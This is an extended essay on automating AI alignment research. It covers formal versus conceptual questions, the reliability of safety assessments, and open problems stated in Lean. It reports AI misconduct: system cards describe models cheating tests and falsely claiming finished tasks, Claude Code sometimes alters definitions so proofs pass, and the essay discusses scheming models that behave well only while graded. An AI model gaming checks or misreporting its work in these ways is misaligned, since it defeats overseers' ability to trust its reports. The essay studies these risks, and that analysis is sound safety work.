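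Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. An AI could therefore prove that a method beats sampling and still leave ARC's researchers unsure whether the method is the kind they wanted.

ARC also conjectured that a mechanistic method can always do strictly better than sampling. After t samples, the expected squared error of a sample average is proportional to 1/t, so its sum over all t is infinite. The stronger conjecture was that there is always a mechanistic method for which this sum is finite. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (4 December 2026), Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample. They also listed several problems for which a finite sum is possible.

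The counterexample does not refute the original principle, so ARC does not have to abandon its plan. Its researchers learned that what they had hoped for does not hold in general. They could interpret the result easily because they had written the question and knew what depended on it.

### Asking an AI to find the theorem

People can also ask an AI to decide what is worth proving. Impossibility theorems are a natural place to start. An impossibility theorem shows that nothing can meet every requirement on a list, even though all the requirements seem reasonable. For example, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved in 2000 that every theory of how to compare populations must accept at least one counterintuitive conclusion. The mathematics is often within reach of an undergraduate, but it is hard to find requirements that people care about and did not already know to be in conflict.

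One writer tried this in three sessions with Claude. Only one of the proofs was about alignment. It showed that an aligned AI agent could not meet five reasonable requirements at once, but this was a trivial special case of a theorem that the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970. Sen showed that no society can always follow unanimous preferences and also leave individuals free to decide certain personal matters, which means that an aligned AI can't do both either.

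The other two proofs were about ethics. In one, about weighing total welfare against the worst complaints of individuals, the result followed entirely from a single definition. The other showed that being unsure which moral theory is correct does not avoid Arrhenius's result. The writer found this somewhat interesting but obvious. A reader noticed that the proof introduced an assumption it never used.

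None of these defects would stop a proof checker from accepting a formal version, because a special case of a known theorem is still a theorem, and so is a result with an unnecessary assumption.

Three quick sessions are weak evidence about what AI can do. The reader suspected that the model had not reasoned at length, and today's models may well do better. Claude also recognised two of the problems without being asked, including the overlap with Sen's theorem. The writer suggests having many copies write dozens of proofs while another model discards those that trivially extend known results. This seems feasible because a model can search for earlier work. Deciding whether a new theorem matters for alignment is harder because there may be nothing to look up.

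### When relevant theorems are rare

This last judgement matters more when proofs are easy to produce. Suppose agents deliver 1,000 theorems about alignment, each with a valid proof and a faithful statement, but only 18 are relevant to real systems. A fairly good reviewer accepts 90% of the relevant theorems and 10% of the irrelevant ones, which comes to about 16 relevant theorems and 98 irrelevant ones. These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar whenever relevant theorems are rare.

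The reviewer accepts about 16 of the 18 relevant theorems and about 98 of the other 982. So only about 14% of the roughly 114 accepted theorems are relevant, even though all of them are true and a competent reviewer has approved them. The next table shows what happens if the reviewer becomes much stricter about irrelevant theorems, or if the agents start from better questions.

| Relevant theorems among 1,000 | Irrelevant theorems the reviewer accepts | Accepted and relevant | Accepted but irrelevant | Share of accepted theorems that matter |
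|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 10% | 16 | 98 | 14% |
| 18 | 1% | 16 | 10 | 62% |
| 200 | 10% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Having more agents does not change these percentages. With 100,000 theorems, the reviewer would accept about 1,620 that matter and 9,820 that do not.

A second reviewer with the same accuracy would raise the share from 14% to about 60%, but only if the two made their mistakes independently. People who share a theory of what matters will often overrate the same theorems, and so will AI reviewers trained on their judgements.

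By contrast, if people establish why an answer would matter before the agents start, more of the theorems will be relevant, and the same reviewer will do much better. The reviewer in the last row of the table is no more accurate than in the first. But the reason given in the problem statement has to be a good one, and a proof checker cannot test that either.

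## Why conceptual work may be the least safe to hand over

People can judge the reason given in a problem statement only by thinking and arguing about it. Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that people have a poor record of judging research this way. He is fairly optimistic about handing experimental alignment research to AI systems, but he worries most about conceptual research.

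### Three ways to judge research

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In what he calls "number go up" work, they use a score. For example, an engineer training a language model can measure how well it predicts text. Anthropic's agents worked in much the same way when they tried to improve a model's benchmark results.

In "normal science", researchers need more than a score to evaluate their work. Biologists, for example, have to ask whether an experiment was well designed, what its results mean and what to try next. These questions are fuzzier, but biologists and physicists have still made a lot of clear progress and agree about much of it. Carlsmith attributes this to experiments, which test ideas against new data, and to formal methods such as mathematics, which let people check each other's reasoning. Progress is harder to judge in fields where one of these is weak. Neuroscientists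 have limited access to the brain, economists often cannot run controlled experiments, and physicists struggle to settle debates about theories that make no testable predictions.

In conceptual research, neither experiments nor formal methods help much. People just think, argue and come to a view. Carlsmith's main examples are philosophy, some political debates and futurism, the attempt to predict how the world will develop. A prediction has a right answer, but it comes too late to help anyone who has to judge the prediction now.

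Whether research counts as conceptual here depends on which checks are available, not on how much thought the work takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count because other physicists could test its predictions and check its mathematics.

Carlsmith's list of conceptual alignment research includes the work on eliciting latent knowledge and on logical induction. The main results of the logical induction work are theorems, and he does not count proving a theorem as conceptual research. But he thinks much of the value of formal alignment work is supposed to lie in the formalisation, which no formal method can check.

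Carlsmith's evidence that people judge conceptual research poorly is that they keep disagreeing about it. Philosophers often agree on which papers are good, but much less on which conclusions are true. Alignment researchers have the same trouble. Carlsmith quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the subject, who complains that people spent ten years arguing over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano and could not work out who was right. Yudkowsky expects an AI's claims to be even harder to check, because he and Christiano were both honest humans and the AI may not be honest or think like a human.

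A reader of the essay suggests that disagreements last longer in philosophy than in science because philosophers can't settle them by collecting more evidence. In any field, a few people may see the right answer early, from hints and indirect evidence. A geologist who believed in plate tectonics could then go to the mid-Atlantic ridge and collect more evidence until the doubters gave in. Without such evidence, bad ideas in philosophy survive, and the people who hold them can rise in the profession and hire others who agree with them.

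There are reasons to be less pessimistic. To build an AI that works at the level of top human experts, trainers need to recognise expert-level work, which is easier than recognising the truth. Conceptual research also needs no laboratory, so an AI could get feedback on it quickly. In April 2025 Carlsmith already found the best models better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates. But he still thinks experts disagree too much, even about which work is good, for people to rely on their own judgement of conceptual research.

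### Judging the work and judging the worker

People usually judge a piece of work partly by its source. Carlsmith distinguishes output-focused evaluation, which examines the work, from process-focused evaluation, which examines whoever or whatever produced it. To check whether a string theory textbook is accurate, a reader can try to follow its arguments, and can also ask about the professors who wrote it and whether other physicists reviewed it.

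The two kinds of evidence depend on each other. Suppose a detective believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. This is good evidence only if the suspect could not have invented such a story. A superintelligent suspect could have, so his story would be very weak evidence.

When people review a colleague's work, they usually know that the colleague was trying to get it right. A manager reviewing code may catch honest mistakes but miss a bug that the programmer deliberately hid, which is fine as long as the manager has good reason to trust the programmer. People have less evidence that an AI system is trying to get it right, so they have to examine its work more carefully. This weakens Leike's argument that people who can't recognise good alignment research from an AI would also fail to recognise it from a person.

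Scalable oversight could help them do that, but Carlsmith doubts that it can make up for every gap in expertise. He imagines asking a large team of ordinary online workers to assess a new result in string theory. They would probably fail even if someone split the task into small pieces and AI systems debated the important points in front of them. Alignment researchers judging work at their own level would be in a much better position.

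Where people cannot judge an AI's work, they have to rely on what they know about the AI. They can look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do, or study how its behaviour carries over from easy tasks to hard ones. For example, if people can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3, they can train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well on level 2, that is some evidence that it will also do well on level 3.

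Carlsmith notes that a scheming AI could defeat this test by behaving well until nobody can grade its work. A reader replies that the test can mislead even if the AI isn't scheming, because training may teach it to produce research that merely looks good to people. Such an AI would score the same as one that does good research at levels 1 and 2, where people grade accurately. The two would differ only at level 3, where nobody can tell them apart. The honest reporter and the "human simulator" in ARC's vault problem are hard to tell apart for the same reason.

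### Whether ordinary science relies on the same judgement

Another reader objects to separating normal science from conceptual research at all, and gives an example. The reader wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The reader says the shorter figure comes from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it leaves mainly by reabsorption. The reader thinks it mostly drifts out.

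Someone who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and might conclude that biology is messy and results depend on the method. To find the mistake, they would have to ask whether the first experiment measured what the researchers thought it measured. The reader suspects that some experimental alignment research contains similar mistakes, and that only conceptual work will find them.

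Carlsmith agrees that normal science takes a lot of conceptual thinking, but says his category is about how people evaluate research. If an AI suggested that the chemical drifts away, biologists could probably design an experiment to test that. He also takes some comfort from the objection. If ordinary science needs this kind of thinking, companies that want to sell AI for biology or chemistry will have to train their systems to do it well, and alignment researchers will benefit.

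The reader answers that, as with software bugs, people can check an objection but can't check that there are none. The reader has seen language models approve work that contained a basic confusion. Carlsmith replies that the same is true when people ask an AI for a better model design. He is looking for reasons why alignment research would be harder to automate than other research, and this difficulty seems to affect all research.

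That reply works better for model designs than for alignment. Carlsmith says elsewhere in the essay that evaluation failures may matter less in other fields, where people can recover and try again.

The commercial incentive may also be weaker than he hopes. One reader imagines an owner who gives an AI $100,000 and promises to reward it if the owner can later withdraw $1 billion. The owner waits a year before paying the reward, in case fraud comes to light. The owner can judge the result without ever understanding the business plan. If companies can automate most of the economy this way, they have little reason to learn how to judge plans in advance, a skill alignment researchers need.

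### How a safety assessment can fail without scheming

Bowkis and colleagues apply the same worry to the decision whether to deploy a new AI. In their chain of agents, each decision rests on an "overall safety assessment", which combines all the research into one estimate of the probability that the next agent is not scheming. They argue that this assessment can be badly wrong even if the current agents are not scheming.

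The argument begins with what researchers can measure. Someone improving an AI's capabilities can train a model, test it on a benchmark and adjust the training. Alignment researchers have only indirect measures, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. Deciding how much evidence these provide about the new agent and combining many such results into one probability are both fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise.

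When people train an agent on their own judgements of conceptual work, it will learn their systematic mistakes even if it has no hidden objective. Its reviewers are unlikely to notice these mistakes, because they would have made the same ones.

Scientists also make errors of judgement, but later work often corrects them. Physicists believed in the aether for decades in the nineteenth century, but eventually abandoned it. Correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, deploying a misaligned AI could be what exposes the error. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* suggests that the lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes these tasks fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that agents have to do such tasks reliably the first time.

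The argument is strongest for errors that appear only in a model capable of causing a disaster, since researchers can correct many others by experimenting on weak models. Nobody knows what share of the important errors appear only in such a model.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to find

Today's models already make false claims about their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two April 2026 system cards, the reports developers publish alongside new models. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed such a task in 29% of samples.

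The two figures measure different things, so they don't show which model was more honest. They also come from extremely difficult tasks, and rates on ordinary work are presumably much lower. But the developers could measure these rates only because they knew that nobody could complete the tasks. If an agent overstated what an experiment implied about alignment, developers would have no such fact to check its claim against.

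People make mistakes and oversell their work too. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find it harder to spot the errors in AI research:

- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice, so the ones that remain are mostly those that people miss.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which tells the model that it is being tested. Reviewers may not think to look for something so odd.
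- Agents often share the same weights, training data and training methods, so many of them can make the same mistake.
- Agents produce more research than people do. Reviewers have to hurry, and they have more possible connections between studies to keep track of.
- A solution for very capable AI may depend on concepts or arguments that people cannot follow at all.

These reasons are plausible but mostly untested. The file name is a good example of a strange mistake, but it is easy to fix once somebody has seen it, and a second AI system could look for others. The effect of training for approval seems more serious, because AI reviewers may share the blind spots it creates.

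The problem could grow when agents start to choose the measures of success too. People invented the "performance gap recovered" score that Anthropic's agents tried to raise. If an agent proposes the next score and it has a subtle flaw, all the work other agents do to raise that score will inherit the flaw.

### Studies that share a flaw

An assessment can be wrong even if every study in it is careful and honest about its own uncertainty. Suppose a new model is in fact scheming, and a company runs three studies that each ought to reveal this. Each study has a 10% chance of being wrong and clearing the model. If the studies go wrong independently, the chance that all three do is

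0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

or one in 1,000.

Now suppose that half of each study's chance of error comes from a flaw that all three share. For example, they may all assume that the model cannot tell a test from real use. There is a 5% chance that this assumption fails, and then all three studies clear the model. If the assumption holds, each study can still go wrong for its own reasons, with a probability q that keeps its total chance of error at 10%:

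0.05 + 0.95q = 0.10, so q ≈ 0.053

The chance that all three are wrong is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about one in 20. Each study is exactly as reliable as before, but the company is 50 times more likely to clear a scheming model than it believes.

More studies of the same kind would hardly help. With ten studies, the chance that all are wrong would still be about 5%, but a company that treated them as independent would calculate it as one in ten billion. Adding one study that did not depend on the assumption, and that also had a 10% chance of being wrong, would cut the chance that all are wrong from about 5% to about 0.5%.

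People may not know which flaws their studies share. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all rely on the "persona selection model", an account of why AI assistants might behave like people. If that account is wrong, all ten may be wrong. Shared flaws can also appear suddenly. A new agent might learn to influence its own training, and every paper that had assumed it couldn't would fail at once.

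A reader of the paper recalls a similar failure in finance before the 2008 crash. Analysts who priced bundles of loans estimated how the risks were connected using data from a period when house prices only rose. Their models fitted that period well and failed together when prices fell. The reader doubts that better ways of combining the evidence would have helped, because nobody involved had a reason to question the assumption behind all of it.

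A company could base its assessment on a few key papers instead, which would make the connections easier to follow. But if an agent chooses the papers, people have to trust its judgement about which ones matter.

Another reader thinks Bowkis and colleagues exaggerate the danger of false confidence, because people will know that AI research is often poor and will give it less weight. Millions of AI-written papers may then change their minds only as much as thousands of human ones would, and the main harm would be wasted effort. Many careful researchers would probably react this way. However, trusting each study less does not fix shared flaws. If the company assumed that each of ten studies had a 30% chance of being wrong, but still treated their errors as independent, it would put the chance that all ten were wrong at about one in 170,000.

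### Automating the experiments first

Carlsmith thinks people can avoid handing over conceptual work until they are better at checking it. He accepts that building superintelligent AI safely will probably take conceptual research that nobody can test. But he is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP will not need major advances of that kind. He thinks it mainly needs much more experimental research like today's. He compares this to building an AI that can do physics, which does not require its builders to do much physics first.

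Once AI systems can do experimental research at the level of top human experts, people could use them to test ways of checking other work. Carlsmith suggests several experiments:

- Researchers could keep recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them.
- They could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether AI help lets those people find them.
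- They could train an AI only on text written before a certain date and ask it to forecast what happened next.
- They could build a simulated civilisation, have AI systems debate what will happen in it, and run the simulation to see who was right.

These experiments could usefully show that a method of checking fails, but showing that a method works where it is needed is harder. Philosophers who plant a mistake in an argument know it is there, whereas the worst errors in conceptual alignment research may be ones that no living expert would recognise. Carlsmith admits that such experiments are harder to run in philosophy and futurism, the fields most like conceptual alignment research. He hopes to use narrower questions on which philosophers agree, such as whether an objection is strong.

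A larger difficulty is that people must decide when an alignment MVP is safe to use. Carlsmith says this decision is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many different results into an estimate of risk. His plan can therefore postpone most conceptual work, but not all of it. He expects that people can make the decision without much new conceptual work that would require AI help. Bowkis and colleagues think errors are especially likely when the results are combined, and they worry that even good experimental research could lead to a misleading overall estimate.

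The plan has a further advantage if the AI might be scheming, because people then cannot rely on what they know about the AI and have to examine its work. A dishonest researcher can mislead others much further with an argument in words than with work that can be checked experimentally or formally. Carlsmith would therefore be more willing to accept experimental research than conceptual research from an AI he did not trust, though he finds the idea of using such an AI at all quite scary.

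### Whether honest effort carries over to harder work

Joshua Clymer is more hopeful that AI systems can do research nobody knows how to grade. In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025), he answers the worry that an AI trained by confused people will only repeat their confusion. He proposes "training for truth-seeking", in which people reward agents for improving their beliefs in sensible ways and reporting them accurately. Graders would check whether an agent changed its mind when the evidence changed and identified the important uncertainties, which they could do without knowing the right answer.

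Clymer would rather use practice questions about how a student loan policy will affect university enrolment than questions about gun laws, because graders with strong opinions on gun laws may reward agents for agreeing with them. Developers would train several agents in slightly different ways. When the developers faced a decision such as whether to deploy a model, they would ask this "parliament" of advisers to do the equivalent of many months of research and debate.

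Clymer claims that if agents start out roughly as earnest as human researchers, and can detect and correct any drift in one another, they should continue to seek the truth on tasks that people cannot grade. He does not claim that they would do so by default. An agent can instead learn to make its reasoning appear sensible to people, which earns the same rewards. Developers could test part of his claim by removing the alignment research of 2020 to 2025 from the training data and seeing how much of it the agents rediscovered.

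One critic says that Clymer treats "slop" as merely bad work, overlooking how subtle its faults are. Clymer replies that agents who really try to improve their work will find these faults at least as well as people would. But the critic's point still applies to the grading, because a grader who cannot see a subtle fault may reward an agent for missing it, even when judging how the agent reasons.

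Clymer also argues that a group of agents with mixed motives is no worse than human society, which often corrects its own failures over time. Another critic answers that people have long experience of how other people change their minds. A lawyer may decide to become a monk, but we know roughly what to expect from both. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that reflect on their goals during years of research, so they may drift in much stranger ways.

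It is hard to dispute Clymer's conclusion that agents as honest and capable as the best human researchers, and much faster, would be at least as good a bet as the researchers themselves. But someone has to establish that the agents meet those conditions. Bowkis and colleagues point out that people can't directly measure whether good behaviour carries over to a task if they can't evaluate performance on that task. They would need either to find a way to evaluate it or to understand training well enough to predict whether good behaviour carries over.

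Clymer does not think theory will provide this. He doubts that people will need tools for extracting an AI's knowledge, or Christiano's more elaborate proposals, and he would focus on experiments that detect and prevent serious misalignment in roughly human-level AI systems. Yet distinguishing an agent that seeks the truth from one that seeks approval is close to the problem Christiano and colleagues were trying to solve.

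### What this means for theory

The arguments above don't justify reserving all conceptual work for people. Bowkis and colleagues expect errors on hard-to-supervise tasks whether people or agents do them, and alignment theorists have disagreed for years even without AI involvement. But people know more about one another's motives, they write less, and nobody has trained them on millions of examples to win a reviewer's approval. These are good reasons for people to make the final decisions about which definitions to adopt and how much a body of evidence proves.

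The reasons against handing conceptual work over to AI systems apply less strongly to letting them contribute. A theorist can ask an AI for counterexamples to a definition, or for an assumption that ten studies share, and check its suggestions. Using an AI as a critic is therefore fairly safe, and the least safe use is relying on it to confirm that an argument is complete.

Stating more of the work precisely enough for a proof checker to verify would also help, because people would then have fewer steps to judge by argument. A theorem can also be useful when experiments share a flaw. If ten experiments all assume that a model cannot recognise tests, a theoretical result that does not need this assumption could reduce the risk more than another ten experiments would. But the theorem will have its own assumptions, which real models may not satisfy.

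One reader of the paper by Bowkis and colleagues hopes for a more ambitious plan, in which AI systems build a complete theory of intelligent agents from scratch, with whatever new concepts it needs. The paper's criticisms seem to apply to this plan at least as much as to testing one AI after another, although the reader thinks they apply only to the testing. People would have to decide whether unfamiliar concepts described the systems they were building, and would have no earlier theory to compare those concepts with.

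Of these responses, only training AI differently could make it safe to hand over conceptual work as a whole, because people cannot make all of it crisp and may be too slow to do it themselves. It also depends most on evidence that nobody has yet. The most useful experiments would train an AI on tasks that only experts can judge, using grades from non-experts, and then have experts check whether it had learned to do good work or only to satisfy its graders. Good results would justify handing over somewhat harder work, but they would be weaker evidence about questions that experts themselves may get wrong.

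## Who writes the questions, and what crisp questions leave out

If people keep the final say over definitions, they will also have to write many of the questions, and AI agents may work through them faster than people can write more. An undergraduate raised this problem in late December 2024 in *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance*. The essay predicted that within months, AI systems would write very hard proofs in Lean, and that posing problems, rather than solving them, would then hold theorists back. The author also wanted a formal proof for every theoretical result, because most models at the time hid or played down the flaws in proofs they could not finish.

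The essay asked alignment theorists to prepare by agreeing on formal definitions of the things they study, without spending time on proofs of known theorems. It also asked each researcher to write 100 to 1,000 questions, so that nobody would lose a week or two deciding what to ask when a strong system came out. The author gave them two to three months, though a reader who broadly agreed thought the opportunity could easily last several years.

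No question bank existed because there was no language to write the questions in, and the author soon found this to be a more basic problem than the deadline.

### What researchers can now write in Lean

After a few weeks of learning Lean, the author found that its users had not formalised most of the objects the questions would be about. These included Nash equilibria (sets of strategies from which no player can gain by changing only their own), probabilistic networks (such as the Bayes nets in ARC's vault problem), and computational complexity (how much time and memory a problem requires). The author started a project to fill these gaps, but it was too big for one student, and the winter break was over.

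Separate teams have since formalised much of this. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (2026) proves in 4,768 lines that every finite game has a Nash equilibrium if players may choose their moves at random. Work on networks includes causal models, which also describe the effects of intervening to change a variable. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes a Lean library that contains these models and the rules for reasoning about interventions, and *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (2026) formalises the intervention operation.

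Complexity is harder to formalise because the usual definitions rely on Turing machines with a limit on time or memory, which are very awkward to formalise. One team wrote about 19,000 lines on Turing machines for a proof checker other than Lean and concluded that they were unworkable for this purpose. *Pursuit of Truth and Beauty in Lean 4* (2026) reports that, as of February 2026, Lean's users had not even agreed on how to define the set of inputs that a Turing machine accepts.

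*Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (Senellart and Gnatenko, 2026) gets around this by using logic to define complexity classes. For example, it defines NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers a computer can check quickly, as the class of properties that a certain kind of logical sentence can express. The library defines 14 classes this way and proves 73 results, each showing that some problem is among the hardest in its class. A theorist could probably use it to state ARC's no-coincidence conjecture, which needs a definition of a polynomial-time verifier.

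All three of the student's examples now exist in some form, but the essay called for definitions that everyone agrees on. As of September, Mathlib still had no definition of any complexity class. *CSLib* (2026) sets out a plan for a shared computer science library that would bring different models of computation together.

Mathematicians already have a problem bank like the one proposed in the essay. In 2025 Google DeepMind launched formal-conjectures, a public collection of open problems stated in Lean. According to *Scaling the mathematics open problem benchmark*, the collection's goals include clarifying what the conjectures mean and showing which definitions Mathlib lacks.

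*Formalizing mathematical AI safety research in Lean* proposes a similar collection for alignment, drawing on theorists such as Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. A person would write every definition and conjecture, and AI would write most of the proofs. The proposer has seen Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, occasionally change a definition to make a theorem easier to prove. Each file would therefore include simple lemmas that should hold if the definitions are right, and a separate program would confirm that the agent had proved the original statement. The proposer asked for $7,000 to $30,000, and the project's funding page shows no bids.

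The proposer concedes that the field lacks good definitions and conjectures more than it lacks proofs. For example, nobody has a good mathematical definition of a "safe" AI system. Better libraries can't fix this shortage of definitions and conjectures.

### The lists that exist

Alignment theorists have been writing lists of problems for years. In *Abstract open problems in AI alignment, v.0.1* (2016), Andrew Critch offered mathematicians two problems, on defining logical control and on bounded rationality. He deliberately skipped the case for their relevance, which was a reasonable way to interest mathematicians. But that case is part of a problem statement, and a proof checker cannot supply it.

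The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes more care over relevance in the research agenda for its Alignment Project. One chapter, *Learning Theory*, covers how training shapes a model's behaviour. For each area, it gives a summary, a paragraph on why the area matters, a list of established subproblems, and a list of questions on which AISI knows of no earlier work.

Some of these questions are much crisper than others. One is how to describe hypotheses so that an agent can calculate its best plan in time polynomial in the length of the description. Another is which choices of training method and model design most strongly favour helpful over deceptive behaviour, but neither kind of behaviour is defined. A third is based on the idea that true explanations form a smaller and more consistent set than deceptive ones. If so, adding rules to a debate should rule out false arguments faster than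 true ones. The task is to state this idea formally and then test it, so whoever takes it on has to write part of the question.

Lists of open problems can be hard to write. In *contributing to an open problems list*, Kumar (2025) asked a mailing list for problems to present at ODYSSEY, a conference on alignment theory. ARC had already sent technical and conceptual questions, and a group working on causal incentives had sent some research directions. Quinn Dougherty, who works on formal verification, replied that he often struggled to write such a list because much of his work was basic engineering.

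Dougherty did suggest one problem, guaranteeing that a piece of code carries no hidden message. His draft definition compared two programs that compute the same thing and required them to match in number of symbols, number of steps and use of inputs. But he had no example of an everyday message that would count as hidden under this definition, and the definition would miss a bribe offer written as a variable name. He had asked GPT-4o about the problem in ordinary language, and it suggested a formal approach, but he did not know enough information theory to tell whether the answer was slop.

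The largest of these lists began as *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey in which Lionel Levine introduces mathematicians to the field and poses eight open problems, sorted by branch of mathematics. He has also opened a public repository, Math for AI Safety (MAIS), with more than 100 pages of problems that Claude and GPT generated.

### One problem from Levine's list

The first problem in the survey, MAIS-01, is about programs that can read each other's code. Two such programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. The argument for this uses a theorem Martin Löb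 published in 1955.

1. If a proof of P exists, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
2. The formal system in which the FairBots search can itself prove this, so it proves "if P is provable, then P".
3. By Löb's theorem, a system that proves a statement of this form also proves P.
4. A proof of P therefore exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

A program that has to finish can only search proofs up to some length k. Two such FairBots cooperate if k is large enough, and MAIS-01 is about how large k must be. The problem is to find the smallest function F such that whenever "if P is provable, then P" has a proof of at most k symbols in the system, P has a proof of at most F(k, |P|) symbols, where |P| is the length of P.

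The first three parts of the problem statement are largely clear. The objects are a formal system and its proofs, although the solver still has to choose the system and how to encode proofs as numbers, and both choices affect the answer. The property is that F is the smallest such function, and a proof would settle whether a proposed F has it. Partial answers are also easy to recognise. Levine would welcome a polynomial upper bound with explicit constants for one standard system, or just a table of the smallest k at which particular pairs of programs cooperate, and an AI agent could start on the table today.

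The reason for wanting an answer is weaker. AI agents that can inspect one another might cooperate where people could not, and might also collude against the people they work for. An exact bound would show how much reasoning FairBots need to cooperate, but language models do not decide whether to cooperate by searching for formal proofs about each other's code, and they usually cannot see each other's weights.

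*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies the more realistic case in which each program has only partial information about the other. In its experiments, more information led to more cooperation. A developer could act on this result by limiting what agents learn about each other, so it is probably more useful than an exact threshold for FairBot.

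The same paper also shows how much can depend on the choice of objects. In 2022, Critch and two colleagues asked what happens when a program called DupocBot plays one called CupodBot. DupocBot is a FairBot with a limit on proof length, so it defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. CupodBot cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. The question did not specify a proof system. Duclaux and colleagues chose one that treats "cooperate" and "defect" symmetrically, so swapping the two words throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length.

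Suppose DupocBot finds a proof that CupodBot will cooperate. Swapping the words gives an equally short proof that DupocBot will defect. CupodBot would find that proof and defect, which contradicts the first proof. So neither program can find the proof it is looking for, and therefore DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. Duclaux and colleagues checked this result in Lean, but they claim it only for their own proof system.

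### Whether AI can pose good questions

Mathematicians who test AI systems regard proving theorems as only part of research. The mathematician Daniel Litt has said that finding the statement of a lemma, a smaller result used in a longer proof, is often harder than proving it. First Proof is a series of tests in which AI systems attempt research problems that mathematicians have solved but not yet published. Its organisers write in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that finding interesting conjectures and the right definitions is at least as important as proving the conjectures. At the time, they had no concrete proposal for measuring whether AI could find such conjectures and definitions.

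People still wrote all the questions in the third batch, which came out in October 2026. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), five systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. A wrong solution could lose points, while a blank answer or an admitted partial result scored zero for correctness. This scoring rewards a system for recognising that it has failed, which matters a lot to anyone who has to read the proofs.

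Other researchers are now building systems that pose questions. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (2026) points out that related work has mostly tried to construct particular mathematical objects rather than to show good taste in choosing problems. In *MECA* (2026), some agents look for methods of proof and refutation that might carry over to new conjectures, and others check whether the assumptions behind those methods still hold.

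The strictest screening is in *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures* (2026), from November. AI referees decide whether a strong researcher should spend substantial time on a proposed conjecture. Each referee has a budget of $3.50 and 60 steps to look for a defect, such as the conjecture being false, already known, easy to prove, or a routine variation that would teach little. The referee must also report any statement that has two materially different readings, and may not recommend a conjecture if it still has serious doubts about it.

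These referees could remove many bad questions with little effort. They could probably have caught some of the defects in the earlier attempt to have Claude find impossibility theorems, such as the special case of Sen's theorem. But their instructions are about whether a conjecture is worth a mathematician's time, so a conjecture could pass easily and still have no bearing on any AI system.

Levine's repository is a more direct trial in alignment. While he slept one night in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable wrote about 200 pages of open problems. He then had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol check whether each problem was still open, well posed and plausibly relevant to AI safety. The problems that passed became the starting point for the repository's main list.

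During this audit, Sol found a gap in Critch's published proof of a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and suggested a repair. Critch corrected the theorem's assumptions, and Duclaux and colleagues have since proved a version of it in Lean. This is good evidence that AI can find faults in theoretical work, but much weaker evidence that it can choose problems worth solving, because another AI system judged the problems and was asked only whether their relevance was plausible. A better test would be whether researchers who did not write the problems change their plans when they see the answers.

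### Problems that are ill-defined or too hard

Some people doubt that a longer list would help much. In the comments on *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, the reader who objected to logical counterfactuals also explains that well-defined problems in agent foundations are often intractable because many of them require proofs about what programs in general will do. Programs are so complicated and varied that most such questions are too hard to answer, and researchers in computability theory make progress only where they find enough structure.

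The natural reply is to add structure, as Duclaux and colleagues did when they chose a symmetrical proof system. The commenter agrees that this can work but warns that a formal version must keep some relevance to AI.

Another of Levine's problems, MAIS-08, comes closer to meeting both conditions. It is based on an experiment in which an AI was trained on a video game where a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to move right rather than to get the coin, and went the wrong way when the coin was placed elsewhere. Levine reduces the game to one dimension and places the coin at random in a small fraction of the training rounds. He asks how likely a small neural network is to learn the wrong goal. The answer is unknown even for a network whose hidden layer has only two units.

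Everything in MAIS-08 is well defined, and developers need to know when training produces the wrong goal. Its weakness is that the network is small, and a formula that holds for two units may not hold for billions. AI systems may also make harder versions of the problem tractable, but this would not help with problems that are still ill-defined.

### Problems that cannot be handed over as exercises

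Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who helped develop logical induction, makes a stronger objection in the same discussion. He doubts that anyone can feasibly direct other people to the parts of the alignment problem that matter. He thinks those parts require investigating what minds are, using both mathematics and introspection. Researchers would have to live with unresolved questions for years and be willing to replace their most basic ideas. He says people seem unwilling or unable to do this, though he admits he could be deluded. He also thinks that three times as much alignment research as the past two decades produced would not come close to solving alignment.

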